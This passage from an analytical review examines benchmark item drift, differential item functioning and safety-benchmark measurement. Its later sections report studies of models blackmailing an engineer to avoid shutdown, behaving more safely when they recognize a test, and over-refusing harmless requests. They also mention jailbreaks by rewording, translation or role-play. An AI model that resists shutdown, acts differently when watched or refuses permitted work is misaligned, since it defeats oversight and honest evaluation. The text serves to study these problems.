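The next study is more convincing because it used five times as many runs per item and much stronger models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 50 times on each of 900 public items. They took 500 items from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge; 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems; and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Between models, they changed only the model's name in the request.

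An item counted as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Xu and Wu's permutation check was better suited to measuring noise than Cacioli's. For each item, they pooled the 100 runs of the two versions, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the whole analysis. At least 95% of the 1,000 repetitions produced no reliable changes.

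| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items improved | Items worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
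| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, some items reliably became easier and others reliably became harder. A single ability can't explain this pattern, because a rise in that ability should not make any item harder.

Some of the changes also didn't last. On Omni-MATH, 23% of items changed in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Many items must have changed in the first upgrade and changed back in the second, so any gains on those items were lost in the next version of the model.

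The drop on IFBench shows how much a gain or loss can depend on the scoring rule. IFBench has a strict scorer and a loose one, which ignores some surface features of the format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict scorer but only 0.04 points below it on the loose one, so nearly all of the loss came from formatting. That loss still matters to a company whose software reads the model's output automatically, but it probably matters less to someone who wants to know whether the model became worse at following instructions in general.

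Gains on SuperGPQA also varied with the benchmark's own difficulty labels. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on the items labelled easy, 2.7 on the middle group and 0.1 on the hard ones. GPT-5.4 had passed 64% of the easy items and 53% of the hard ones, so there was room to improve on both. A new set with the same mix of labels might reproduce the overall gain of 3.8 points, but a new set of only hard items might show no gain.

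Xu and Wu's percentages don't show how common such changes are on benchmarks in general, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' results were likely to vary. In a trial with 30 items from each candidate benchmark, they looked for items that at least one of the three models passed between 10% and 90% of the time. These made up 70% of the Omni-MATH items but only 7% of the MMLU-Pro items, so they left MMLU-Pro out. The share of changed items would presumably be much smaller on a benchmark where nearly every item is a certain pass or a certain failure.

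Evaluators who run each model only once will struggle to tell which items have changed. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one run per item and model. Across the nine comparisons, 175 passes turned into failures, but only 87 of these were on items that had reliably got worse. The single runs also missed more than half of the 202 reliable losses.

### Drift across generations

Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or discrimination. It amounts to DIF with time periods as the groups. School testing organizations check for it because a drifting scale would distort measurements of how much pupils had learned. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021), for example, documents a routine check on a test that tracks pupils' progress.

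In *Benchmark Drift*, a student project for Stanford University's AI measurement course *CS 321M* (2026), Keao Xu looked for drift in results for 3,326 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The data covered four model families and four quarterly cohorts. Xu fitted a variant of the two-parameter IRT model to average scores on subtasks, which are groups of similar items.

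The order of difficulty of 24 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, was nearly the same in every model family, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between pairs of families. The order of discrimination was less stable, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.93. On MATH-HARD, a set of difficult mathematics problems in seven subtasks, difficulty and discrimination were about equally stable. Keao Xu attributes the difference to families improving unevenly across the varied skills in BIG-Bench Hard, whereas MATH-HARD tests a narrower skill.

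That may be right, but seven subtasks are very few for estimating a correlation. The correlations also compare families rather than quarters, so they provide little evidence about drift from one generation to the next. Averaging over a subtask would hide most of the movement that Cacioli and Xu and Wu found, since gains and losses on items within it cancel. A stable order of difficulty also does not rule out DIF. If one subtask were a full logit easier than expected for newer models but kept its place in the order, the correlation would not change.

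### Model families

Even if a model family has an advantage on some items at equal ability, this might not affect a leaderboard with thousands of items. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured the effect by rescoring models on the items with the least DIF between families. They used existing responses to five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, and sorted the models by name into the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

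Selecting items and scoring models with the same data would be circular, because the selected items would partly reflect those models' quirks. Many of the models are also closely related to others from the same account, or "owner". Zheng and Yang therefore split the owners into two halves. They used the models in one half to choose the items, fixed that selection, and scored the models in the other half. They then swapped the halves, so no model was scored on items that its owner's models had helped choose.

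To estimate DIF, they first fitted a statistical model with many dimensions of ability, without using information about which family each AI model belonged to. This reduces the risk that a family's strength in, say, law will look like DIF on every law item. For each item, they then estimated how far each family's log-odds of passing differed from the log-odds predicted by those dimensions. The item's DIF score was the gap between the most and least favoured families.

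Keeping only the items with low DIF scores could easily have changed the mix of topics or made the test easier. To guard against this, Zheng and Yang sorted the items into cells by topic and difficulty and kept the half of each cell with the lowest DIF scores. They weighted these items so that each cell counted as much as it had in the full benchmark.

Halving a test also makes its scores noisier, so some models change rank whichever items are kept. The control was a set of 1,000 random halves, each with the same number of items from every cell and the same weighting as the low-DIF half. If models change rank much more often on the low-DIF half than on the random halves, a shorter test alone can't be the reason.

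The main comparison was between models that came from different owners and families and had full scores within one point of each other. In the table, τ is Kendall's rank correlation between full and low-DIF scores. It would be 1 if all the models were in the same order on both scores.

| Benchmark | τ, all models | Near-ties reversed, low-DIF half | Near-ties reversed, typical random half |
|---|---|---|---|
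| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings held up well, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all model pairs from different families changing places. But on four of the five benchmarks, a lead of less than a point was unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, the order of 47% of these near-ties reversed on the low-DIF half, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

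WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, was the exception. Even random halves reversed about a third of its near-ties, and choosing low-DIF items made no detectable difference. WinoGrande does have DIF between families, since the pattern of advantages in one half of the owners correlated at 0.47 with the pattern in the other half. These advantages may largely cancel out over the whole test.

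Differences between families explain only part of the effect in the other four benchmarks. Near-ties between models of the same family also reversed about 10 points more often on the low-DIF half than on random halves. Low-DIF items must therefore differ from the rest in some other way that affects rankings. The effect between families was 7 to 18 points larger, depending on the benchmark.

The result held in several other checks, although its size varied. When Zheng and Yang also matched the random halves on how well they separated strong models from weak ones, the excess over the random halves fell from 17–29 points to 14–24. With a different method of estimating ability, it was 8–23 points. The excess remained in the four benchmarks when any one family was left out.

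Zheng and Yang had much less success in explaining DIF. They took 50 items from each benchmark that had high DIF in both halves of the owners, and paired each with a lower-DIF item from the same cell. Two language models labelled the 250 pairs for features such as spatial or temporal reasoning, without being told which item had the higher DIF. None of the ten yes-or-no features met the criteria they had set in advance. The largest difference, on spatial and temporal content, was 9.6 points in one model's labels and 0.8 in the other's.

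The labels were broad, and nobody checked them against human experts, so a narrower explanation could still exist. Similar training data, contamination and answer formats could produce advantages that recur across a family's models but can't be seen from an item's subject. The many-dimensional model may also have missed some real abilities. For these reasons, Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF half is a better test. Removing high-DIF items also didn't correct a bias towards one developer, since no family gained from the removal on every benchmark.

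Zheng and Yang cite one earlier study of this kind, a Stanford course report by Yiqing Liu on BIG-Bench Hard. Liu selected items by their DIF and found that this changed the gap between Llama and Qwen models that were not used in the selection. Liu had no matched random sets for comparison, so it is harder to tell how much of the change was due to DIF.

### The same items in other languages

Translated benchmarks allow a different kind of test, because the same models answer what is supposed to be the same question in each language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 open models on two of these benchmarks for *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* MGSM contains 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their version of Global MMLU has 400 knowledge questions in seven.

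The study used the Rasch model to estimate each item's difficulty separately in every language. To put the estimates on a common scale, it used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. It then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier in another language than in English, after accounting for the overall difference between the two languages.

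On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF. Rates by language ranged from 34% to 63% on MGSM, with Swahili and Telugu the highest, and from 21% to 69% on MMLU, with Swahili the highest. Across all tested items, including those without significant DIF, the average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU. If a model had a 50% chance of passing an item in English, a shift of 1.14 logits against it would lower that chance to about 24%.

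An item can be flagged because a mistranslated word makes it harder, or because a correct translation uses a word the models rarely saw in training. In the second case, the item is sound and the models have a real weakness in that language. The anchors correct for a weakness that affects all items equally, but not for one that affects wordy problems more than short ones. Either explanation is compatible with the high rates for Swahili and Telugu. Bilingual readers could distinguish the two by checking the flagged items, but the study did not include such a review.

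The choice of the Rasch model may also account for some of the flags. When Dhar and colleagues fitted a model that let discrimination vary, the ranking of items by discrimination differed greatly between languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between languages on MGSM was 0.19 for discrimination and 0.53 for difficulty. If models are much weaker in one language, unequal discrimination can look like a shift in difficulty. The anchors also have a weakness, because Dhar and colleagues chose them from the same responses they later tested.

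Model rankings again carried over from one language to another much better than item properties did. Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch results in one language to select half of the items, then ranked models on those items in another language. For models left out of the fitting, the median correlation with the ranking on all items in the second language was 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may well handle Swahili and Telugu better.

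### Students and chatbots

The study that compared students with chatbots instead looked for exam questions that chatbots answer unusually well or badly. In it, Zeinfeld and colleagues tested six chatbots, 20 times each, on a 22-item school chemistry test and a 40-item mathematics section from a university entrance exam. Using logistic regression, they flagged ten items on each test.

On one flagged chemistry item, about the conservation of matter, 98% of chatbot answers and 48% of students' answers were correct. On another, which required reading a diagram of particles in solution, 48% of chatbot answers and 92% of students' answers were correct. The experts who read the flagged items thought that chatbots did well when a formal rule determined the answer, and that students did better on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations.

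These are plausible descriptions of real differences in skill, but the experts knew which group each item favoured and did not read unflagged items for comparison. The chatbot group was also just repeated runs of six models. Zeinfeld and colleagues' Mantel-Haenszel results are hard to use because their signs are probably reversed. They show a chatbot advantage on chemistry items where the chatbots did far worse, and a disadvantage on those where they did better.

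### From changes on items to gains on a fresh set

The gains in the version studies could carry over to other items even though pass rates on individual items moved a lot in both directions. Suppose an update raises the pass rate by 40 points on 17 of 100 items, lowers it by 40 points on 6 and doesn't change the rest. The average gain is 4.4 points. If the 100 items are a random sample from a larger pool, and the model's training didn't favour them over the rest of the pool, the expected gain on another 100 items from the pool is also 4.4 points.

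The movement makes that second gain harder to predict. The difference between the gains on two such sets has a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the update had instead raised 11 items by 40 points each and lowered none, the average gain would be the same but the standard error would be about 1.8. A gain of 4.4 points on the first set and 1 point on the second is therefore weaker evidence of contamination when many items have moved, some up and some down.

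DIF between model families matters more for comparing two developers' models than for judging one developer's progress. Suppose an item is one logit easier for every Qwen model than for other models of equal ability. Replacing it with an item that has no DIF could reverse the ranking of a Qwen and a Llama model with close scores. But both the old and the new Qwen have this advantage, so it cancels when we subtract one's log-odds from the other's. It would distort the measured gain only if it changed between versions, which Zheng and Yang did not study.

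The same reasoning applies to translations. An item can be harder in Swahili for both versions of a model without changing the gain in logits. Differences in discrimination do change the gain, and Dhar and colleagues found large ones between languages. This is a reason to expect gains of different sizes on an item and its translation, but they didn't measure gains, so it remains a prediction.

Xu and Wu's data would be a good starting point for a direct test of whether gains carry over to other items. They drew their 100 Omni-MATH problems at random from a pool of 452, so an evaluator could give the same three models the other 352. If GPT-5.5's gain of 7.3 points was not due to which problems happened to be drawn, the model should gain about as much on the rest. The 452 problems were already public, though, so the models may have trained on all of them, and only newly written problems could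 rule that out.

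## What has been found on safety evaluations

Safety benchmarks usually measure what a model tends to do, whereas mathematics benchmarks measure what it can do. For example, a model that refuses to write a phishing email could probably write a good one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls these tendencies propensities, to distinguish them from capabilities.

More mathematical ability is always better, but a model can be too cautious as well as too compliant. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore use an ideal band for a propensity, with a lower and an upper limit. Suppose caution runs from −3 to +3. A request for a phishing email calls for caution above −1, and a question about popping a balloon calls for caution below +1. An update that moves a model from −2 to +2 produces a gain on the phishing request but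 a loss on the balloon question, which the model now refuses to answer. Some benchmarks test specifically for this refusal of harmless requests, called over-refusal.

Scoring is also less certain than in mathematics. An evaluator can check a number against an answer key, but usually needs another language model, a trained classifier or a search for stock refusal phrases to decide whether a reply is harmful. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from the same models more than once. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests scored with a classifier, a model's results typically differed between runs on 2.8% of the items. They differed on 25% of the items on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and scores each answer by comparing it with reference answers. An evaluator who ran an old and a new model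 once each on TruthfulQA could therefore see different results on a quarter of the items even if the update had no effect.

A model trained to satisfy one judge may learn that judge's quirks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) scored each trained model with a judge not used in its training, a simple way to rule this out.

Training on a mathematics benchmark's problems defeats its purpose, but developers have good reasons to train on prompts like those in a safety test, because they want their models to refuse harmful requests, including the ones in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, consider such training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). As a result, a set of safety items may not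 be independent of the models it tests, even if no item has leaked.

### Saturated datasets

Many safety datasets have become too easy for gains to show. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, examined Stanford University's HELM Safety, which averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five include harmful requests that a model should refuse, and on three of those four, the 81 models in the audit had average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every item. These datasets are saturated for current models, though weaker models might still fail enough items for them to be useful.

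Saturation can hide an important improvement. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the three, has only 100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful reply to 1% of such prompts has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and a model that does so for 0.1% has a 90% chance. The two could therefore get the same score even though the second gives a harmful reply one-tenth as often.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many prompts an evaluation needs for a result with no harmful replies to be convincing. If a model's harm rate is *p*, the probability that it gives no harmful reply to *n* independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. To keep that probability below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Few safety benchmarks have enough prompts for the rarer harms.

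Even a result with no failures on 30,000 prompts would apply only to prompts of that kind. The same work distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding harm in general. Attackers have obtained harmful answers by rewriting requests in the past tense, translating them into other languages or framing them as role-play, so a model that refuses every plainly worded request may still be easy to misuse.

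### One refusal score or several?

HarmBench, the fourth set, had an average pass rate of 67%, which left enough failures to analyse item by item. Stewart and colleagues used it to test whether a single disposition, which they call harmful refusal, could account for the results of all 81 models on 398 items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 place the request in a longer scenario ("contextual"), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two language models had rated each reply on a five-point scale, and the audit counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top rating.

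The team hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several item response models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden responses. They repeated this with five different splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual response. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of a pass would score about 0.63.

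| Statistical model | Number of dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best model with a single dimension | 1 | 0.322 |
| Any item may depend on any dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| One dimension for each item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| One dimension for each harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

The improvement from 0.322 to 0.258 means that the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-dimensional model did better in all five splits. Using seven dimensions helped only slightly more, so the number of dimensions remains unclear, but the data are evidence against there being only one.

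The audit also reports a log-loss of 0.470 for a two-parameter model with one dimension, but that figure should be ignored because the fitting went wrong. The Rasch model, a special case of the two-parameter model, had a log-loss of 0.330 and also fitted the training responses better, which can't happen if the general model is fitted properly. Using 0.470 would make the case against a single score look much stronger, and Stewart and colleagues rightly use 0.322 for their main comparison.

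Much of the separation comes from the copyright items. Scores on the standard and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.79, while copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends heavily on whether it has memorized them, which has little to do with declining a dangerous request. With the copyright items removed, two dimensions still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). The single-dimension model in that comparison was a two-parameter model, the kind that had fitted badly before, so I would treat the remaining difference with some caution.

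A gain on HarmBench can come from a change that most people wouldn't describe as refusing harm. If a developer added a filter for song lyrics and books that raised the pass rate on copyright items from 40% to 80%, the HarmBench score would rise by ten points, but the model would be no more likely to refuse to help with a cyberattack.

### The items that favoured one developer

Stewart and colleagues then looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method. To set the threshold, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF and recorded the most extreme odds ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its odds ratio was more extreme than 95% of these, which was supposed to keep the chance of any false flag at 5%.

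Matching the models on a single HarmBench score flagged 13 items, while matching them separately within the standard, contextual and copyright items flagged only one. Logistic regression showed a similar drop, from 17 flagged items to two. With matching within the seven harm topics, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged two items, both on cybercrime.

One explanation is that the single score created most of the flags by combining different dispositions. If one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing direct requests, two models with the same total, one from each developer, will differ on both types of item. Each item may work the same way for both developers' models once they are matched on the disposition it measures.

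But narrower matching can also hide a real difference between developers. Suppose one developer trained its models on prompts much like HarmBench's copyright items, which made all 100 items easier for those models by the same amount. Because the copyright score comes from those same items, the models would appear to have a stronger disposition to protect copyright, and no item would stand out. New copyright requests in a different style could show whether the advantage was specific to HarmBench.

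Matching within item types seems to have reduced the differences but not eliminated them. At a less strict threshold of 5% for each item, chance alone should flag about 20 of the 398 items. Matching on the single score flagged 94, and matching within item types still flagged 50. Some of that excess may arise because models from the same developer aren't independent test takers, although the simulations assumed they were.

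The audit also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models passed 78% of the items on average and the open ones 51%, yet the strict threshold flagged no items. The audit did not compare older and newer versions of the same models, so it doesn't show how much of a gain on HarmBench would carry over to other items.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

A developer may report gains on several benchmarks, not just HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. For the 134 models with complete results, they estimated a separate ability on each benchmark and then looked for fewer underlying factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

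They call the main factor refusal strictness. It links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, all of which reward refusals of harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a gain on both is little more informative than a gain on one. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

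The other two factors are "truthfulness", which links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, and "contextual harm", which links AdvBench (a set of plainly harmful requests) with a health benchmark, Health-ORSC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three, because some of their statistical criteria supported two and others three. All of the criteria ruled out a single factor.

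Another reason for doubt is that the factors may partly separate ways of scoring rather than kinds of safety. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, and smaller automatic scorers judged the two in the truthfulness factor. Only the two in the contextual-harm factor were scored by searching for fixed phrases. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test the refusal of harmful requests, so by content they seem to belong with HarmBench. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help settle this.

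A plain average over the eight benchmarks can reward indiscriminate refusal. If a model update adds ten points on each of the three benchmarks that reward refusals, lowers the OR-Bench-Hard score by ten and changes nothing else, the average rises by 2.5 points. Reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard makes the combined score more statistically consistent, and its ranking can then be recovered more accurately from a few items. But a higher score on the reversed benchmark means more refusals of harmless requests, so the added consistency doesn't make the combined score a better measure of safety.

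*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also found that many safety benchmarks hardly correlate with each other, in a set that included tests of bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The exceptions were three jailbreak benchmarks, which correlated strongly with one another. We should therefore not expect a model that improves at resisting jailbreaks to also improve on bias or sycophancy.

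### Short tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used their results to build three shorter tests, one for each factor, each with 25 fixed items. These ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered mainly for truthfulness.

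An adaptive test chooses each item according to the model's previous answers. About ten items chosen this way estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank in longer tests, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Shorter tests would let developers check safety more often during training, but they don't show whether a gain carries over. The researchers chose the items using three-quarters of a pool of models and checked them on the remaining quarter. If a developer then trained a new model on prompts resembling the chosen items, its score on those 25 items might no longer predict its score on the rest of the benchmark, let alone on new items.

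### Bias scores that follow reasoning

A gain on a safety benchmark can also come from better reasoning. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, examined this with 100 open models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 items. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional item response model without specifying which benchmarks were meant to measure safety. The fitted model had two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how scores on some of the safety benchmarks correlated with each.

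| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusal and over-refusal | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic content | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

(Ai2's published correlations with safety are negative for HarmBench and similar benchmarks, presumably because the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary.)

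The BBQ benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what instead of assuming that the older man struggled with the app. A model can fail because it is biased or because it loses track of the story. Newer models that reason better may therefore score higher on BBQ, including on new items, without being any less biased.

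BBQ may still measure bias. If all 100 models were similarly biased, their scores would differ mainly because of reasoning. Bias could also be a separate disposition that the two dimensions don't capture, since most of the benchmarks that defined the safety dimension test responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

On WMDP, by contrast, more capable models score worse, because they know more and the benchmark treats a lack of dangerous knowledge as a good result. A developer could therefore "improve" the score by releasing a weaker model. ToxiGen correlated only weakly with either dimension, probably because it is close to saturation, with an average score of 92%.

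Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright items were much less related to safety than its other items. This supports the audit's conclusion with a different set of models. However, all of Ai2's models date from before April 2025, and a different mix of benchmarks could have produced different dimensions.

### Does safety training carry over?

The factor studies compare many models at one time. To find out whether a gain carries over, researchers need to train a model for one safety test and measure it on others. Kutasov and colleagues did this at Anthropic. Their main test puts a model in a fictional ethical dilemma and gives it a chance to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

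The team tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. They also tried training data in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
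| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the test alone. Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit, which checks for misbehaviour in many other situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The gain from training on similar dilemmas would probably recur on new dilemmas written the same way, but it did not extend to the wider construct the test is meant to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues had found the same pattern when they trained models on reworded benchmark items.

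Other broad training helped too. Anthropic trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents didn't mention the test scenarios. Training on the constitution documents and then on ordinary examples also improved results on the broader audit, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

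The quality of the answers in the advice data also mattered a great deal. They had been carefully rewritten, and without the final rewriting step the model still misbehaved on 19% of the test cases. The carryover from training therefore cannot be attributed only to the difference between the training data and the test. Because the team compared many versions of its data on the same test, the separate audits are better evidence than the 1% figure.

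Results from Anthropic's released models are consistent with the experiments. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on the dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of the training data.

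The choice of test can determine whether a model appears to have become more or less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested a small Llama model before and after training on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The trained model gave far fewer harmful answers on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful prompts. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have been wrong about whether training made the model safer.

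Researchers have run more cross-tests on safety judges, which are models trained to recognize unsafe behaviour. In *TRACE* (2026), a judge trained by ordinary fine-tuning on one set of agent records did well on a similar second set but much worse on a third with different tools and attacks. When trained on the third set and tested on the first, the judge gave the same verdict almost every time. *TRACE*'s own method did better. *ATBench* (2026) found that training on artificial agent records improved a judge's performance on real ones. *BabelSafe* (2026) likewise found that a classifier trained only on its data did well on six other benchmarks. However, a model that can recognize unsafe behaviour may still behave unsafely.

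### When a model recognizes the test

A safety gain can carry over to several item sets and still not extend to ordinary use. This can happen if the model has learned to recognize tests and behaves more carefully when it does. Suppose that a model recognizes a share *r* of the items as tests. Its expected score is

r × (safe replies when it recognizes a test) + (1 − r) × (safe replies otherwise).

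Suppose a model replies safely 98% of the time when it recognizes a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't. An update raises *r*, the share of tests it recognizes, from 20% to 80% but changes nothing else.

| Item set | Old score | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original items | 75.6% | 92.4% | 16.8 points |
| Fresh items with the same recognizable features | 75.6% | 92.4% | 16.8 points |
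| Fresh items that the model never recognizes as tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The gain carries over fully to a fresh set that copies the old one's style. Careful matching makes a fresh set more useful for detecting memorized answers but less useful here, because it preserves the features that the model recognizes. Benchmarks from different developers can also share those features. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench are both full of openly incriminating wording that real attackers would rarely use.

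Models can recognize some tests from very little text. Joe Needham, who has studied test recognition in language models, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified XSTest as the source of a single question about stabbing a balloon. The model had been asked whether it was being evaluated, which may have led it to look for signs of a test.

*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes training three model families on documents about seven typical features of evaluations, after which the models scored safer on safety benchmarks. Learning how tests are built was therefore enough to raise scores, without any training to refuse harmful requests.

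*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests. When they weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognizing tests had improved its measured behaviour, though interfering with a model's internal features can have other effects.

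Results are less consistent for smaller open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 HarmBench prompts, with and without added sentences. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If they were careful only during tests, telling them the situation was real should have increased compliance. They may instead have been responding to any sign that the request was serious.

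In this study too, the results depended on how the replies were scored. Each of 140 comparisons tested one model on an original prompt and an altered version of it. Twenty-one showed a statistically significant difference when a language model scored the replies, but only one did when the scoring relied on keywords.

Nayan and colleagues also tested whether models could tell evaluation transcripts from ordinary conversations. Given one of each, the best model ranked the evaluation as more likely to be a test in 71% of pairs, compared with 82% for people and 50% for guessing. On another dataset, which varied the format and purpose of the prompts separately, the best result was 62%, and some models that had done well before fell to about 50% because they had mostly been recognizing the format. The difference between recognizing a format and recognizing a test may not matter much for carry-over,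 since a model that becomes more careful whenever a prompt has a benchmark-like format will do better on all items in that format, whether or not it detects that it is being tested.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave more safely. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in compliance between situations they took to be observed and unobserved. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios like Anthropic's. However, a model could recognize a test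 without saying so.

An analysis of item responses may also fail to reveal that a model is being more cautious during an evaluation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then ran them on HarmBench. They checked for the effect with a person-fit statistic, which measures how unusual a model's pattern of passes and failures is for its estimated ability, and set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 90% of runs when the extra caution applied only to one category of harm, and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase. It flagged only 35% when the caution applied to every item, because the model then looked like an ordinary one with a stronger tendency to refuse.

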